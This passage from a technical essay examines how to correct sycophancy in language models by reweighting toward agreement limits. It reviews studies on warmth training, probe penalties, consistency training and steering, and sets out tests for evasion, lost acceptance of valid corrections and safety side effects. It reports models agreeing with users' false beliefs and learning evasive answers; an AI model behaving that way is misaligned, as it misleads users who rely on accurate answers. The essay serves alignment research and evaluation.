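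Gaikwad gives a lower bound on the loss from a different three-way conflict, in which three objectives each score a different response highest on the same prompts. The combined loss is at least the share of such prompts times the smallest margin by which any objective scores its top response above the others. If the conflict affects 10% of prompts and the smallest margin is 0.3, the combined loss is at least 0.03, whatever weights the developer chooses.

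Combinations that are barely possible are harder to notice. Suppose only 1% of the trained policy's responses are warm without agreeing, while 40% are warm and agree, 5% agree without warmth, and 54% do neither. A policy can still reach 30% agreement and 50% warmth, but this takes a penalty of 3.3 on agreement and a bonus of 3.1 for warmth. The resulting policy produces warm disagreements 20 times as often, and its divergence is 0.47 nats, nine times as much as in the original example. If warm disagreements were ten times rarer to begin with, both weights would grow by another 2.3. A fifth of the model's output would then be responses that it originally wrote once in a thousand attempts, and few developers will have checked their quality.

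Large weights with opposite signs are therefore a reason to inspect the responses that the correction favors most. If those responses are poor, the developer can fine-tune the model on written examples of warm disagreement and start again, or relax the targets. Qiu relaxes them automatically, much as penalized calibration does for surveys, by penalizing each miss by k/2 times its square. Each rate then misses its target by its weight divided by k. With k = 100, a weight of 2.5 means a miss of 2.5 percentage points. The weights stay finite even when the targets are incompatible, and the developer can see which targets conflict from the size of the misses.

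### Four professions at once

Khalifa and colleagues tested several exact targets together on their GPT-2 model of Wikipedia biographies. They asked for 40% of biographies to be about artists and 40% about scientists, with 10% each for business and sports:

| Profession | Target | Before | After | Share of required change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% | 78% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% | 74% |
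| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% | 77% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% | 75% |

Khalifa and colleagues describe the results as close to the desired rates for all four professions. That overstates the result for science, which reached only half of its target. Measured in log-odds, however, training covered about three-quarters of the required change for every profession, whether the share had to rise or fall, though the figure for business is imprecise because its share barely had to change. With the single target of 50% women, training covered a similar fraction, 78%. Training seems to have moved the network in the right direction but not far enough, and the shortfall was not noticeably worse with four targets than with one.

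The 10-point tolerance in the search for the weights explains less of the shortfall here than it might for the single target. It applied to the four errors combined (the square root of their summed squares), and the final combined error is about 22 points, so more than half of that error must have come from something else, most likely training.

Four further experiments combined a limit on an average with a ban. Every biography had to be about one profession, and half of all biographies had to be about women:

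| Profession | Share in profession, before | Share in profession, after (target 100%) | Women, after (target 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The original model wrote about women 7.4% of the time, so both rates rose sharply in every experiment. The rarer the profession was initially, the lower its final share. Science had the worst result on both targets. If gender and profession were independent in the original model, fewer than one biography in 1,000 would have been about a female scientist, yet half of the target policy's biographies must be about female scientists.

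The two rates also don't determine how often the model met both goals in the same text. If 74.7% of biographies are about scientists and 28.8% are about women, anywhere from 3.5% to 28.8% could be about female scientists. A developer who cares about the combination has to measure it directly, and can constrain it with a score that is 1 only when both conditions hold.

### Warmth, refusal and sycophancy

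The best evidence on whether the running example's link between warmth and agreement is realistic comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to preserve the content, and fine-tuned five models on the result, ranging from Llama-8B to GPT-4o. They then asked the models questions with verifiable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

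Warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points on plain questions, 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. About 4 of the 11 points are specific to prompts with a false belief. The rest should not count as sycophancy, since it also appears when there is no belief to agree with.

A control experiment makes it unlikely that fine-tuning itself caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This suggests that a developer can reduce warmth without losing accuracy, but combining high warmth with low agreement looks harder.

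Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a weaker and less consistent effect, according to a preprint of the same study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The instruction still raised errors by up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 points in Llama-70B when users stated false beliefs. The strength of the link therefore depends on how the developer makes the model warmer, and the study did not test a third method, an exponential tilt. Fine-tuning can change the responses within each group, but a tilt does not. The developer has to estimate the covariance for a tilt from their own samples, with a human or a detector labeling each response for both behaviors.

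The warm and original models, however, refused harmful requests at similar rates on AdvBench, a standard set of such requests. This is reassuring for a developer who plans to adjust warmth, but warmth and refusal could still be related. If a model refuses nearly every request in a test, refusal has almost no variance there, so its covariance with anything else must be close to zero. A link could still appear on borderline requests, where the model sometimes refuses and sometimes helps. The test also doesn't measure refusals on false-belief prompts, where a penalty on agreement could make a model more likely to decline to answer. Before relying on the correction, the developer should measure refusal and agreement on the same prompts and, if the two have negative covariance, add an upper limit on refusals.

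## Testing the corrected model and comparing other remedies

A reviewer who receives a corrected model has to find out whether it resembles the policy that the theory describes, and whether that policy was the right one to aim for. The theory makes predictions that the reviewer can check. In the four-response example, suppose also that the trained policy endorses 90% of users' true beliefs:

| Measurement | Trained policy | Exact projection | A failing model | Likely cause of the failure |
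|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false beliefs | 46% | 30% | 38% | Detector errors, unfamiliar prompts or incomplete training |
| Agreement with true beliefs | 90% | 90% | 82% | The model resists users whether or not they are right |
| Corrections among non-agreeing responses | 46% | 46% | 30% | Training taught evasion |
| Divergence from the trained policy (nats) | 0 | 0.054 | 0.195 | Training changed more than the limit required |

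### The rate on new prompts

The projection places the model exactly at its limit, so about half of all random samples will show a rate slightly above it. The reviewer therefore needs to set a tolerance in advance. Suppose the limit is 30% and the reviewer wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 33%. A model at exactly 30% has about a 66% chance of passing with 1,000 test prompts and a 99% chance with 4,000. These figures assume correct labels, so people have to check the detector's labels on the new model's responses.

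The test prompts should also contain forms of pressure that the training prompts did not. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) challenged Llama 2 with a standard phrase similar to "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Reinforcement learning raised the share of truthful answers after this challenge from 12.4% to 36.6%, but the trained model's share was only 16.7% when they reworded the challenge to "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect".

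Conversations need a separate test, in which the reviewer challenges the model's answer without giving a reason and records whether the answer changes. A model that gives up fewer correct answers may also keep more wrong ones, so *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both. It finds that the balance between the two depends on how much the model is allowed to write before answering again. With room to reason, a challenge that contains no information can still lead the model to correct a mistake. The test should therefore allow replies as long as those in the deployed product.

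The reviewer can replay recorded conversations or hold new ones, and it is safest to do both. The first answers in a recording come from the trained model, and the corrected model might never have given them. In new conversations, the two models defend different answers, which makes their rates harder to compare.

A test can also be too easy to show whether training worked. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B never gave in to "Are you sure?" before or after training. On a different test, in which the user suggested a wrong answer, its sycophancy rate fell from 71.5% to 55% after training.

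### Agreement with users who are right

If agreement with false beliefs falls from 46% to 30%, the model may have become better at telling true beliefs from false ones, or just less willing to agree. An odds ratio distinguishes these cases. The trained policy's odds of agreeing with a belief are 9 if the belief is true and 6/7 if it is false, a ratio of 10.5. If the model becomes less willing to agree in general, both odds halve and the ratio stays at 10.5. If the correction affects only false beliefs, only the second odds halve and the ratio doubles to 21.

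In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented Llama-3-8B with both sides of each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". He then steered the model by adding to its activations a fixed vector computed from the difference between disagreement and agreement. Steering reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, mostly matters of taste, but also by 14% on true statements. A test of false statements alone would have missed this loss, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

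Testing both sides also avoids wrongly labeling the model sycophantic. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually disagreed that movies are better than books, so it had a stable preference.

The reviewer should include cases where the model starts out wrong and someone corrects it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) measured how often models adopt an answer suggested by the user or by a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. In half of the questions, the suggestion would have corrected a mistake. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the trusted source 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus looks far less sycophantic, but it also ignores most good evidence. The odds that Sonnet adopted an answer were about 14 times higher when it came from the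 trusted source than when it came from the user, while for Opus they were only 1.4 times higher.

Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect. They mentioned only the user, but models also followed the trusted source less. Across the four frontier models in the study, the two drops had a correlation of 0.87.

### Quality inside each group

Since an exact projection leaves the mix of responses within each group unchanged, the reviewer can compare the two models one group at a time. In the example, 46% of the trained policy's non-agreeing responses correct the user, and the rest evade the issue. If only 30% of the new model's non-agreeing responses correct the user, training reduced agreement partly by teaching evasion. With 200 non-agreeing responses from each model, the difference has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a 16-point drop would be clear.

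The comparison should use responses to the same prompts. In the earlier health and history example, the shared penalty raises the health prompts' share of the agreeing responses from 75% to 78%, so a pooled sample would differ slightly even after an exact projection.

A model that passes this test may still need repair. In the four-response example, preference training raised the share of long endorsements among agreeing responses from 67% to 89%, and the projection leaves it at 89%. If long endorsements are more persuasive or contain more invented evidence, a user who receives an endorsement is worse off than before preference training. Reweighting between agreeing and non-agreeing responses cannot fix this. The developer needs a separate penalty on the worst endorsements or a remedy that changes the responses themselves.

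### Divergence beyond the minimum

The reviewer can estimate the new model's divergence from the trained policy by sampling responses from the new model, calculating each one's probability under both models, and averaging the log-ratios. By the Pythagorean identity, if a model agrees exactly 30% of the time on the example prompt, this divergence equals 0.054 nats plus the model's divergence from the exact projection, so any excess over 0.054 nats is change that the limit did not require.

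Splitting the average by group shows where the unneeded change occurred:

| Responses | Share | Average log-ratio, exact projection | Average log-ratio, new model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 30% | −0.431 | −0.400 | 0.031 |
| Do not agree | 70% | 0.262 | 0.450 | 0.188 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.195 | 0.141 |

Nearly all of the excess here comes from responses that do not agree, so the reviewer should read those first. If the model instead agreed only 25% of the time, the minimum divergence for that rate would be 0.095 nats. Overshooting the limit would then account for 0.041 nats of the excess, and changes within the groups would account for the rest. When the test covers many prompts, the reviewer does the calculation for each prompt and averages the results.

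Few trained networks will come close to the minimum divergence. A shift of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.3 nats over 300 tokens, more than five times the minimum in the example. The excess over that minimum is therefore more useful for comparing candidate models than as a pass/fail threshold. It also includes divergence from improvements, such as replacing evasions with corrections.

A small divergence can hide a rare but dangerous change, so the reviewer has to test other behaviors directly rather than rely on general knowledge scores. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on sycophantic data while adding a sycophancy vector to their activations, a method meant to keep the weights from learning the trait. As the steering grew stronger, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, varied by at most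 2.1 points. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe prompts on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench rate ended where it had started, while unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise, but a reviewer who used only one of these benchmarks could have reached the wrong conclusion.

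### Penalties from a linear probe

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted a sycophancy score from the reward, as the minimal correction does. Their score came from a linear probe, a single layer trained to recognize sycophantic responses from the reward model's internal activations.

The penalty was tested on feedback about 300 poems. The user claimed to like or dislike each poem, and GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was more positive than feedback given without a stated opinion. Under best-of-N selection with the ordinary reward, the user's opinion influenced the feedback more as N rose to 32, but with the penalty, this sycophancy fell.

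Papadatos and Freedman chose the penalty weight so that the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the reward. This rule does not depend on how much of the behavior is allowed, so it can penalize a model that needs no correction. Suppose the base model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, and the reward has a standard deviation of 1 but does not favor agreement. A constraint that agreement must not increase then requires no penalty, but the rule, applied to a yes-or-no score, gives λ = 1.64, which cuts agreement to 8% at β = 1.

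A developer can keep the probe and calculate λ from a limit instead. A probe is a good choice when training needs a score for every response that takes little compute, and the developer can access the reward model's activations. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle, and they leave the trade-off between control and performance for later work.

### Training on better answers

Fine-tuning on good examples can repair the responses inside each group, which a projection cannot do, but it is difficult to make the improvement generalize. Papadatos and Freedman describe an experiment by Jerry Wei and colleagues, who paired survey questions about language research with correct answers that ignored the user's opinion. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced sycophancy on that survey by an average of 20% across four models, but it did not help on political or philosophical questions.

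Consistency training takes its examples from the model itself. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had each model answer questions that included no user opinion, then trained it to give the same answers when the user suggested a wrong one. This made Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic without lowering their MMLU scores. Training on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on both sycophancy and MMLU, except that it tied on sycophancy for the smallest model. A variant that matches internal activations instead of answers raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy from 49% to 64%.

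Consistency training suits a model that answers well until a user expresses an opinion. If the model's answer without the opinion is wrong, the training preserves the error. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test used only wrong suggestions, so a developer who adopts the method should add a test in which the user's correction is valid.

### Rewarding correct answers

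Beigi and colleagues compared several remedies on questions with known answers. They also took 1,000 questions that a model had answered incorrectly, had the user tentatively suggest the right answer, and counted how often the model accepted it. The table gives results for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, in that order:

| Remedy | Accuracy when the user states an error | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
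| None | 8.1%, 11.5% | not reported |
| Prompt to think step by step | 9.3%, 7.5% | 60.9%, 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic disagreement | 23.8%, 21.6% | 27.4%, 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 31.4%, 37.0% | 35.9%, 50.2% |
| SMART | 42.6%, 50.3% | 64.8%, 79.6% |

SMART, the paper's own method, searches over chains of reasoning and rewards each step that reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, and it did best on both measures. Fine-tuning on synthetic disagreement made the models more accurate under pressure, but they then rejected more than half of the valid corrections. The table ranks the remedies, but it omits the acceptance rate for the uncorrected models, so it doesn't show how much each remedy reduced acceptance of valid corrections. Part of SMART's gain comes from better answers in general. After a challenge, Qwen with SMART was right 59.6% of the time,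 slightly more often than the original model was without any pressure.

A reward for correctness is a good choice when a program can check the answers. It gives evasions no credit, so it can reverse a shift from correction to evasion. The training prompts must include users who are right, or the model can earn the reward by always disagreeing.

Mohsin and colleagues extended this approach to questions without a checkable answer by writing two opposing sets of evidence for each question. Their reward has five parts, including a bonus for following the evidence supplied and a penalty for agreement. Training with this reward reduced sycophancy toward suggested wrong answers by 15 to 17 percentage points across five models, even though the training prompts contained no pressure of that form. It did not reduce moral sycophancy or uncritical acceptance of the user's framing. Some of their other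 scores should be read with caution, because two are negative on a measure defined as an average of probabilities, which cannot be negative.

Changing who labels the preferences would address the bias before a reward model learns it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are more biased when they judge answers to their own prompts, but this still appears to be untested. A researcher could test it by giving the same pairs of responses to each prompt's author and to an independent rater, training a reward model on each set of judgments, and comparing m₁/m₀. Independent raters would help only with new data and would not prevent an increase like OLMo's, much of which came from preference pairs that nobody had judged. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues for replacing many preference judgments with explicit prohibitions but offers no experiments.

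### Prompts and steering

System prompts and steering vectors suit urgent fixes because they require no retraining and a developer can withdraw them immediately. However, prompts alone can backfire. In tests by Beigi and colleagues, telling Mistral to think step by step lowered its post-challenge accuracy from 18.3% to 11.9%.

Steering vectors built for other purposes can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested existing vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. On philosophical questions, these had on average 68% of the effect of a vector built for sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. Random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy in Qwen on average, so part of the effect in that model may come from disturbing it. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, Qwen answered all 16 factual test claims correctly,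 though a sample that small is still compatible with an error rate of up to 17%.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found evidence that sycophancy is hard to remove selectively because it shares weights with useful updating. When they set to zero 1,000 weights chosen for supporting sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, the model kept its general abilities but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When they instead chose weights that supported updating from reliable sources, about a third were the same. For comparison, repeating the original selection with new examples reproduced 70% to 85% of the weights. A network trained with an agreement penalty may rely on the same shared weights, so it could also accept fewer valid corrections, even if the penalty applies only to false beliefs.

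### The missing test of minimality

Shapira and colleagues proved that their penalty is minimal but left open whether it preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a coarser method. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have settled this question. Mohsin and colleagues cite the proof, but they chose their reward weights through ablations and did not compare them with the minimal penalty.

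The nearest evidence concerns forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science and tool use, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of supplied answers. At the same level of performance on the new task, imitation destroyed more of the model's earlier abilities. A curve based only on the divergence between the original and final models, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. (They put the original model first in the divergence, the opposite of the order in the projection.)

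In a small image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer, so many ways of labeling the images were perfectly accurate. The researchers could calculate exactly which of these was closest to the network's original outputs. Training on that labeling preserved the network's ability to recognize clothing better than reinforcement learning or training on arbitrary correct labels did. This result supports minimal change as a way to protect unrelated skills, but the experiment involved neither sycophancy nor preference training.

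A direct test would compare remedies at the same true rate of agreement. Hand-tuned penalties on the same detector would add little to the comparison because, in theory, they lead to the same policy. Synthetic data, consistency training and steering would be more informative because they can also change the responses within each group. Researchers would measure each model's excess divergence, its quality on ordinary requests, and how often it accepts valid corrections and refuses harmful requests. If quality fell as excess divergence rose, developers would have a practical reason to prefer the minimal correction. However, a more distant model might serve users better.
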